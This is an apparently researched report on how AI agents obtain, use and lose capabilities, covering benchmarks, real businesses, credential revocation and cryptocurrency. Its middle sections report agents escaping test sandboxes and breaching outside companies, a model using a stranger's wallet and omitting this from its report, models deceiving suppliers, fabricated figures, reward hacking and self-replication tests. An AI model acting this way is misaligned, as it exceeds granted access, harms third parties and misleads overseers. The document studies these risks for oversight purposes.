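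That peak came during a "Hype Train", an event that viewers keep going by giving subscriptions and other gifts (Tubefilter, *It’s happening*, 2026). By 26 January, Jynxzi was back in first place with 81,676 subscribers (Horetski, *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer*, 2026), so Neuro-sama's channel had lost about half or more of its subscribers within the month. But the channel had been running in its current form since late 2022, which is a long time for novelty alone to hold an audience.

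*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 334 fans of the AI streamer Neuro-sama, along with interviews with 12 fans and an analysis of livestream logs. It found that loyalty depended more on a consistent character than on seeming human. Fans often paid for a chance to influence the show, for example by buying a highlighted message that gave Neuro-sama a new topic. The researchers recruited in fan groups, and 77% of those surveyed watched at least three times a week, so the results explain why fans stay but don't show how many people would become fans.

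This standing is also hard to credit to the AI system alone. The channel belongs to Neuro-sama's developer, who streams as vedal987. If fans value the character's consistency, he could probably replace the model without losing them, as long as the character still seemed the same. An artificial character's standing may therefore be somewhat easier to transfer than a person's, because its name, appearance, voice and instructions can all change hands. It would be harder to transfer to a stranger, since the audience knows the developer too.

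Enjoying an AI's performance is also different from relying on its work. A viewer loses very little if Neuro-sama talks nonsense, and may even prefer it, but a maintainer who accepts bad code could expose everyone who uses the project to the flaws in that code.

### Does disclosure reduce persuasion?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. Experiments suggest that people mostly don't discount what an AI system tells them, even when they know it is AI. If they did, disclosure would be a fairly easy way to separate a system's persuasive skill from its effect.

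Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told participants that the author was an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels, though older participants responded less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written. The data are from 2024, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views.

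Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a live chatbot on 1,500 British adults in July. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim of persuading them.

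The AI label may have failed because participants already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of every group, including those who saw no label, realised that they were talking to a chatbot. Participants did learn something new from the instructions, which also led them to find the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and to support stronger penalties for it. A principal that lends its name to a persuasive agent can therefore lose standing even when the agent succeeds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the parts of the disclosure together, so it isn't clear which mattered most, and the effect might weaken as people get used to it.

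Other studies have found that labels do affect what people think of the source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. This fits the division between skill and standing, because people can be persuaded by an argument without thinking highly of its author, but will usually approve code or send money only if they trust whoever is asking.

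### Could cheap persuasion undermine itself?

If anyone can send a thousand well-written appeals for almost nothing, people may stop believing strangers, and such appeals would lose their value. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a version of this possibility but consider the evidence for it weak so far, since labeling messages as AI-written hasn't made them less persuasive. However, the people in those experiments had agreed to read a message, and distrust might take effect earlier, when someone decides whether to open it.

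There is some evidence of this. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which engagement fell when content had an AI label, and others in which labels made people less likely to believe true claims. Matplotlib's policy is a clearer example. The project tightened its rules because of poor contributions from earlier users of AI, and then rejected MJ Rathbun's proposal under those rules, regardless of the code's merits.

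Lower trust may not reduce the number of messages. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-written email costs 0.1p and 2% of recipients reply, so each reply costs 5p. If distrust cuts the reply rate to 0.2%, each reply costs 50p, which may still be worth paying. For a person who spends five minutes on each email, at £12 an hour, the same drop would raise the cost of a reply from £50 to £500. The honest human sender may therefore give up long before the automated one. Each sender also gets the full benefit of its own extra message, while the resulting distrust falls almost entirely on other senders.

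Filters and identity checks could reduce the volume more directly, but would also make it harder for a new furniture shop to reach a hotel that has never heard of it. The existing shop, or an agent writing from its email account, would lose much less, because the hotel remembers the forty chairs.

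## In what ways can an AI system obtain capacity?

An AI system can obtain capacity in five ways. A principal can grant it, as the shop's owner did by connecting the shop's email account so that the agent could write from it. The system can also buy capacity, earn it, build it, or take it without authorisation.

| Route | What the system must already have | Who must cooperate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
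| Granted | Nothing, as long as somebody wants to use it | The principal, and any service that has to accept the agent | Nearly every agent in use |
| Bought | Money and a way to pay | A seller | Small purchases within set budgets |
| Earned | Some skill, tools and usually starting money | Customers, and whoever holds the account they pay into | Profits in simulation, mixed results in real businesses |
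| Built | Somewhere to write and run code | Often nobody | Strong for software, weak for physical work |
| Taken | Access to some system, and the skill to go beyond what it permits | Nobody knowingly | Several incidents during tests and training in 2026 |

In practice, the routes overlap. An agent might buy data with a card its owner gave it, write a report from the data and earn a fee for it. When an agent seems to have obtained capacity for itself, it therefore helps to ask how much somebody had already given it.

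### Granted or bought

An AI system can be granted capacity even if it performs poorly. Claudius, an AI shopkeeper that Anthropic installed in its own office, lost money in its first months, and Anthropic responded by giving it more capacity. *Project Vend* describes adding software for keeping customer records, a second machine in San Francisco, and machines in New York and London. Anthropic was running an experiment. An ordinary employer would be less patient, but might also give a struggling agent better tools before giving up on it.

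An AI system needs money and a willing seller to buy capacity, and so far the money has mostly come from a grant too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods on behalf of the company's employees. One agent wrote that its user had let it spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. It offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent replied enthusiastically.

An AI agent that buys physical goods needs somebody to collect, store and use them, whereas computing time or access to a database is useful as soon as the payment clears. The capacity that agents buy will therefore probably consist mainly of services, at least until they can rely on robots or hired workers.

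### Earning money in a simulated business

The best-known test of whether an AI system can earn money is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. The model searches for suppliers, orders stock by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The machine costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year, so the starting balance won't cover it. The run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

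Suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they promised, or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the test measures whether a model can trade and whether it can keep working sensibly for a long time.

By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance on Vending-Bench, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. These are averages of only five or six runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average.

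The leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices, sometimes by dishonest means. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and that Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 made up rival bids, broke agreements with competing agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A real supplier who discovered such conduct could refuse the next order or sue, so profits that depend on it may not carry over to a real business.

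Scores can also be too low if the model recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relaying a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading the benchmark's paper and spent the year suspecting that its suppliers and customers were fake. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. The suspicion was correct, but it makes the result a poor guide to how the model would run a real machine.

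### Earning money from real customers

Project Vend tested the same idea with a real machine. In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers and set prices, while people from Andon Labs restocked the machine.

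Claudius lost money as a shopkeeper. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their cost, and that it had an "identity crisis" during which it claimed to be a person. Most of its mistakes came from being too eager to please, which was a serious weakness because its customers enjoyed testing it.

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic also kept changing the software and procedures, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models. The Decoder reports that Claudius still made legal errors and that people could still manipulate it.

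A related kiosk in a newspaper's office did much worse. It started with $1,000 and had a second AI agent as chief executive. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The second agent had the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper it supervised, and evidently did little to prevent these mistakes.

These machines had a large advantage over most new businesses because somebody had already put them in front of customers. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines with more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at over $14,000 and specifies that this isn't profit.

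In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and try to make a profit by selling to the public. The fifteen businesses listed include a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. All fifteen have lost money, between $18 and $503 each, for a total of $2,742. Five of them have made 12 sales between them, and the other ten have sold nothing.

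New businesses often lose money at first, so some of these may recover, but their results so far contrast sharply with the simulation. The agents could evidently set up a website and offer something for sale, but hardly anybody came. In the previous section's terms, they had a little reach and no standing. Andon Market, with a $100,000 budget and a shopfront, hadn't made a profit by August either.

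### Earning money from freelance work

Freelance work avoids some of this difficulty, because the client has already decided to buy something. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) measures how often AI agents can do such work well enough for a client to accept it. It uses 240 projects collected from professionals on Upwork, including 3D models, videos, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few much more expensive projects raised the average cost to $632.60. An agent succeeds if human reviewers judge that a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's.

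When *Remote Labor Index* appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (about 38 of the 240 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

The agents also had more to work with, so better models don't explain all of the increase. The budget per project rose from at most $30 in the original tests to $50 in the newer ones, or $150 for Fable 5. In the newer tests, a second agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one. A human freelancer has to pay for most of these things.

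The agents still fail on most projects, and some failures would be hard for a client to spot. For example, GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and a realistic picture of a bathroom. It delivered a good-looking picture, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of producing it from the 3D model, which was crude and untextured.

Nobody paid the agents this money, either. Each agent got its brief from the researchers, so it didn't have to find a client, agree a price or answer questions. The index also leaves out work that requires direct contact with clients. It therefore measures only one part of earning a living, doing a job that somebody has already offered.

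### Can an agent pay its own way?

Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts at paid jobs and succeeds with probability *p*. Each success pays *r*, each attempt costs *c*, and the fixed costs are *F*. On average, the surplus is

*n*(*pr* − *c*) − *F*.

The term in brackets is the margin on one attempt. If it's negative, more attempts increase the loss. If it's positive, the agent breaks even after *F* / (*pr* − *c*) attempts.

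In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 jobs in one month and succeeds on 20% of them. Each success pays $200, each attempt costs $25 in computing, and the fixed costs are $500. The margin per attempt is 0.2 × $200 − $25, or $15, so the surplus is 100 × $15 − $500 = $1,000. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Case | Calculation | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 × ($40 − $25) − $500 | $1,000 |
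| Success rate falls to 15% | 100 × ($30 − $25) − $500 | $0 |
| Platform closes the account after 30 attempts | 30 × ($40 − $25) − $500 | −$50 |
| Same closure, and the platform keeps $400 in unpaid fees | As above, minus $400 | −$450 |
| Paid reviewer adds $20 per attempt and raises success to 35% | 100 × ($70 − $45) − $500 | $2,000 |
| Unpaid helper gives time worth $10 per attempt | 100 × ($40 − $35) − $500 | $0, though the accounts show $1,000 |

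A fall of five percentage points in the success rate removes the entire surplus. Account closures also cost the agent money, because it has already paid its fixed costs and can no longer spread them over many jobs. It could open another account, but if setup costs $300 and each attempt has a $15 margin, the new account has to last more than 20 attempts to make a profit.

A paid human reviewer may be an excellent investment for an agent, as in the fifth row, but unpaid help can make the agent look self-sufficient when it isn't. Project Vend's results would look different if Claudius had paid market wages for restocking and for the engineers who kept improving its software.

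The agent also needs enough money to survive a run of failures. If it has $250 left after paying its fixed costs, it can afford ten attempts, and it would fail all ten about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). An agent that earns more than it spends on average can therefore still go broke before its first payment.

The freelance results give a rough idea of whether a real system could earn more than it spends. If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn 15.8% of the average payment of $632.60, or about $100 per attempt. It would make money if an attempt cost less than that, but lose money if it used its whole $150 budget. The Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects took people longer, which gives some support to the assumption of equal success. But using the median payment of $200 instead of the average, Fable 5 would earn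 about $32 per attempt.

Clients' reactions would probably make matters worse. At Fable 5's success rate, about five in six clients would receive work they could reasonably reject, and few freelance accounts would survive the resulting bad reviews. The agent could try to submit only its good work, but it would have to recognise which work was good. When researchers used an automated judge to assess GPT-5.5's projects, it passed 17.9%, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge passed every project the human reviewers accepted, about two-thirds of what it passed would still be unacceptable.

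The payment *r* may fall too. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* reports a survey in which 28.7% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. If many agents compete for the same jobs, the price should move towards the cost of computing, leaving each agent with a small margin. But some of the work may move back to people, since 36.6% of the freelancers said they had been asked to fix or finish something AI had produced.

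### Building tools

An AI system that can run code can also write programs for its own later use, usually without help, which is an inexpensive way to lower *c*. In a project run by human researchers, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped develop the control software that made the robot arms described earlier so much cheaper to run.

Laurente-Ticong describes a separate test in which nine models wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, including every attempt to play a toy piano or use an abacus. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages.

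But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed only five dishes. When they got a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it. The models could write and keep useful programs, but none that made the robot's fingers work.

Building is also limited because it rarely gives an agent new permissions. If the furniture shop's agent writes a script that pays invoices, the script still needs a credential from the bank. A new program mostly lets an agent do faster, or more reliably, what its tools and accounts already allowed. Sometimes it also lets the agent do things nobody had realized those tools and accounts allowed. For example, an owner who lets an agent save files and schedule programs may not expect it to leave a program running after the task is over.

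### Taking capacity without authorisation

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents used systems or accounts that nobody had offered them. The most serious began in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. Its agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no direct access to it, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that they gained access to internal datasets and credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a computing provider, and a user's account on another service. OpenAI's first report understated the damage, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

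The agents seem to have been trying to do well in the tests. They shared advice on a message board they had set up, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the hardest 22%. This looks like *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in a way its developers didn't intend. The agents had internet access and other companies' credentials, but apparently wanted them mainly to solve the tasks.

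The agents had access for longer than necessary. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call let the tests continue. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents only on 20 July, when it concluded that they were probably responsible. OpenAI also acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The agents took a good deal of capacity for themselves, but OpenAI had supplied the computing power, tools for attacking software and shared network they started with.

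Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The earliest breach was in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. As at OpenAI, the agents were working on security exercises when they reached targets outside the exercises, so the breaches are better evidence of what the models can do than of what they would do in an ordinary job.

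In another case, a research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay a network fee after failing to get free test tokens. On 26 June, the model was updating a trading program and had to publish code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain where fees are paid in test tokens. Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts* reports that OpenAI had given the model no funded wallet and no permission to use anyone else's.

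The testnet tokens have no market value. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* adds that the model didn't move any of them to another wallet and the owner lost only the fees. So the model gained use of someone's account for long enough to finish its task, but no money it could spend elsewhere.

The model's reasoning is more worrying than the sum involved. It considered whether using the wallet was ethical, concluded that the tokens were effectively abandoned and worthless, and went ahead. It didn't mention this in its final report. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the model relied on its own judgment of what would do harm, when it should have had the owner's consent. The same reasoning could lead an agent to use real money if it decided that the owner wouldn't miss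 it.

OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, three months after it happened, while reviewing older activity. The Paypers also describes a model that used an exposed API key without authorisation, then made up the figures it couldn't retrieve. In both cases, the agent was stuck on a task and had enough freedom to use a credential that had been left accessible.

In all these cases, the agents also took what they needed for their current task. None is known to have saved money or computing power for a later purpose, though capacity taken for an immediate task can still do a lot of damage. The cases don't show how often agents take capacity this way, because developers chose which incidents to publish and the two sets of break-ins occurred in tests designed to bring out hacking ability.

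### Could an agent support itself and spread?

To survive without a principal, an agent would have to combine several ways of obtaining capacity. *RepliBench*, which AISI published in April 2025, tests the abilities it would need with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), running the copy on new machines and keeping it running there.

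The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when AISI counted only the hardest versions. Models could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights that had weak protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to set up copies that would last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

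The benchmark's original scores counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts will pass the task about half the time. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but a bank that sees nine failed identity checks will probably block the tenth.

AISI also tested the abilities separately, whereas a real agent would need to succeed at them one after another. If an agent had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It could raise its chances by retrying some of the stages, but it would also face people trying to stop it.

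Some of the gap between the tests and real conditions has probably closed since then. In 2025 it was reasonable to doubt whether an agent could get out of a restricted environment and into another company's systems, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did both. Agents show much less sign of progress at earning money. A copy running on rented machines has to pay rent every month, but Andon Labs' fifteen AI-run businesses have made twelve sales in total.

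## How can capacity be lost or taken away?

An AI agent on rented machines loses them if it stops paying the rent. More often, somebody decides to withdraw an agent's capacity, and several parties can do so at different points between the model's text and its effect. For the furniture shop's agent, they are:

| Who | What they can withdraw | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The principal (the shop's owner) | Permission, the budget, the connection to the shop's accounts | The model, and anything it holds with someone else's permission |
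| The model's developer | Access to the model | The accounts and the money, which another model could use |
| A service, such as the mail provider | The account or the key, or some of its speed through a *rate limit*, a maximum number of requests in a given time | Its accounts elsewhere |
| The payment provider | The card, or the use of funds it has frozen | Tools that cost nothing to use |
| A court | Whatever it can order one of the others to withdraw | Whatever lies beyond the court's reach |

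Unlike the others, the developer mainly removes planning capacity. If the developer cuts off the model, the shop keeps its email account and bank balance, and the owner can connect a different model to them. A developer can't cut off a model whose weights the shop has downloaded and runs on its own computer.

### Expiry, revocation and spending caps

*Expiry* is the simplest kind of withdrawal because nobody has to act when the time comes. Suppose that at 9:00 the authorisation server issues the shop's agent an access token valid until 10:00. On each call, the mail server compares the expiry time with the clock, and from 10:00 it refuses the token. But the client usually also holds a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for a new access token. Expiry therefore stops an agent only if something prevents renewal.

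*Revocation* is the withdrawal of a credential or permission before it would have expired. The owner opens the account settings and disconnects the agent, and the authorisation server cancels the refresh token. What happens to the current access token depends on how the mail server checks it:

- Some tokens contain their own expiry time and the issuer's signature, so the mail server can check them without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the mail server doesn't learn of the revocation and keeps accepting the token until 10:00.
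- Other mail servers ask the issuer about the token on every call. The agent then loses access almost at once, but each call needs an extra request, and nothing works if the issuer's system is down.

A *spending cap* works differently. The payment system keeps a running total and refuses any charge that would take it over the limit.

In an invented example, the shop's agent gets stuck in a loop and buys the same road report twice a second, at 50 cents a call. The owner revokes its access just after the agent has received a new one-hour token. The seller checks the token without contacting the issuer, so the agent can make 7,200 more calls before the token expires, at a cost of $3,600. A $400 spending cap would stop it after 800 calls, in just under seven minutes. If the agent made 200 calls a second, the cap would stop it after four seconds, and the loss would still be $400.

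More generally, let *r* be the number of calls per second, *c* the cost of each, *D* the time before somebody revokes the token, *T* the time for which the token still works after that, and *C* the cap. The loss is at most

min(*C*, *rc*(*D* + *T*)).

Engineers can shorten *T* by issuing tokens that last five minutes, which cuts the 7,200 calls to 600. But *D* is often much larger. OpenAI took 23 days to contain its agents after the first alert about them, and three months to discover that a model had used a stranger's wallet. With delays this long, shortening a token's life from an hour to five minutes makes little difference.

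A spending cap also has to be designed carefully. If an agent with a daily cap of $400 has spent $390 and sends twenty $5 orders at the same moment, a poorly designed system may check each order against the old total, approve all twenty and let the agent spend $490. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the money for one order before it checks the next. Even when it is enforced correctly, a $400 daily cap permits $12,000 of spending over a thirty-day month. A spending cap also doesn't limit free actions, such as sending 7,200 insulting emails.

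Limits set in advance protect against failures that happen too quickly or quietly for anyone to intervene, but the owner has to predict what to limit. Capacity can also be withdrawn later, which protects against failures nobody thought to limit, such as an agent that stays within its budget while annoying customers. This works only if the owner notices the problem in time.

### When a developer withdraws a model

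Developers withdraw models routinely. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 that it would end API access to GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A program that requests one of them after that date gets an error, because OpenAI doesn't redirect the request to a newer model. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day.

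Replacements exist, but they aren't identical. TecAdmin calculates that the recommended substitute for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output. The substitute also rejects one of the old model's settings. An attentive operator can deal with this in six months, but an agent that nobody has looked at since the spring will stop working.

Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on 12 November. OpenAI wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and accused Elon Musk's companies of breaking contracts before. Its agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change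 of ownership.

The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for. Cursor kept the models it already had, but OpenAI withheld future ones immediately.

Cursor's users had good substitutes. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, by the chief executive's count. OpenAI was withdrawing only its contract with Cursor, and developers could still use the same models by entering their own OpenAI API key, going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud service, or running OpenAI's extensions alongside Cursor. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

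The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family (The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). Cursor therefore lost about three months of access to new models.

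The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, so the threat of withdrawal may have achieved something that withdrawal would not have. This is hard to judge because neither company has described the protections in detail and OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

OpenAI also withdrew capacity from its own systems in September 2026, this time by removing the tools rather than the model. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models, with "tool use" defined broadly. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents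 over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

OpenAI could presumably continue any work that didn't need tools, and it still had its less capable models. It committed to resuming training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the pause had probably ended by then, at least in part. OpenAI could act within days because it controlled the model, the tools and the machines. A furniture shop that wanted to do the same would have to contact its mail provider, its bank and its model's developer separately.

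### Can a website turn an agent away?

Amazon has tried to keep AI shopping agents out of its store with a lawsuit and a technical block. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms.

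Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a 2016 ruling against a company called Power Ventures allows a platform to revoke a third party's access even when users have voluntarily shared their login details. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge applied similar reasoning to Comet and temporarily barred its assistant from Amazon.

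The ban seems to have lasted three weeks at most. According to a blog post by Kaizen (2026), it was suspended on 30 March pending appeal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

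The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they limited the ruling to the facts of the case.

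An agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop from there might therefore get a different answer, even if the customer notices no difference.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026)). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge trimmed the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, without deciding whether Amazon is right (Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026)).

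The technical block was much faster and needed no court order. Meta launched its Muse agent on 8 September 2026, and on 20 September people who sent it to Amazon got a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the store's Conditions of Use. Muse lost access to one very large shop, but its users could still buy from Amazon themselves or send Muse elsewhere.

Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out a weakness in Amazon's position. Its Conditions of Use are an agreement with the shopper, and Meta isn't a party to it. If Amazon enforced them by closing the shopper's account, it would shut out a paying customer along with the agent.

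### What withdrawal can't undo

Revoking a permission affects only future use of it. Once the hotel has read an email from the shop's agent saying that its chairs will arrive on Thursday, the owner can only send a correction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan, Kevin Wei and colleagues, proposes *rollbacks*, ways to void or reverse what an agent has done. These are practical for a database with backups, but much less so for a plank that somebody has already cut. A service can help by delaying when an action becomes final. If the mail server holds each message for ten minutes, revocation can still do some good during that time.

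If someone has copied the shop agent's key, deleting the agent's copy isn't enough. The service has to stop accepting the key, and the owner must then give a new one to every legitimate program that used it. Amazon complains that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials". If that is true, blocking Muse would not erase the stored passwords, so customers would have to change them.

An agent may also have passed permissions to other agents. Suppose the shop's agent gives a courier firm's agent a credential for booking the hotel's loading bay. If the owner later disconnects the shop's agent, the courier's credential keeps working unless the issuer recorded that it depended on the shop's agent.

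Cui and colleagues describe a hierarchy of permissions for a single user's agent, in which denying access to the card details also denies permission to place orders. The same principle would be useful between companies, but each issuer would need to know which credentials came from which others.

### Assets behind a private key

An AI's money is hardest to take away when it is held in cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that this access creates kinds of AI harm that don't arise with ordinary money. Banks can identify their customers, halt payments and freeze accounts, but a blockchain has no equivalent institution, so generally nobody can stop or reverse a transfer. Blockchain addresses also don't reveal who owns them, which makes it hard to find whoever is responsible.

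They are also concerned about *smart contracts*, programs stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The operator may be horrified, but in most cases nobody, including the contract's creator, can delete or alter it, and it can go on attracting victims after the agent has stopped running.

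Marino and Juels also argue that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability. Agents with many different goals have a reason to acquire cryptocurrency because they can exchange it for almost anything, including the computing power they would need to copy themselves.

In one cited incident, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. In another, an attacker tricked an agent called AIxbt into sending about $100,000 in ether. These cases show that mistakes and thefts can be expensive when nobody can reverse a payment. Neither case shows an agent using a blockchain to resist its owner.

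Much of the cryptocurrency world does have points of control. The companies that issue stablecoins can block an address and freeze the tokens in it, and exchanges can refuse to turn suspect coins into dollars. Some wallet services hold their users' private keys, so they can refuse to sign transactions. Marino and Juels acknowledge these controls but consider them easy to avoid. An agent could use an exchange in a country with lax rules, choose a stablecoin whose issuer makes fewer checks, or hide the source of its money with a *mixer*, a service that makes transfers harder to trace. They also point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, even though issuers can freeze the tokens.

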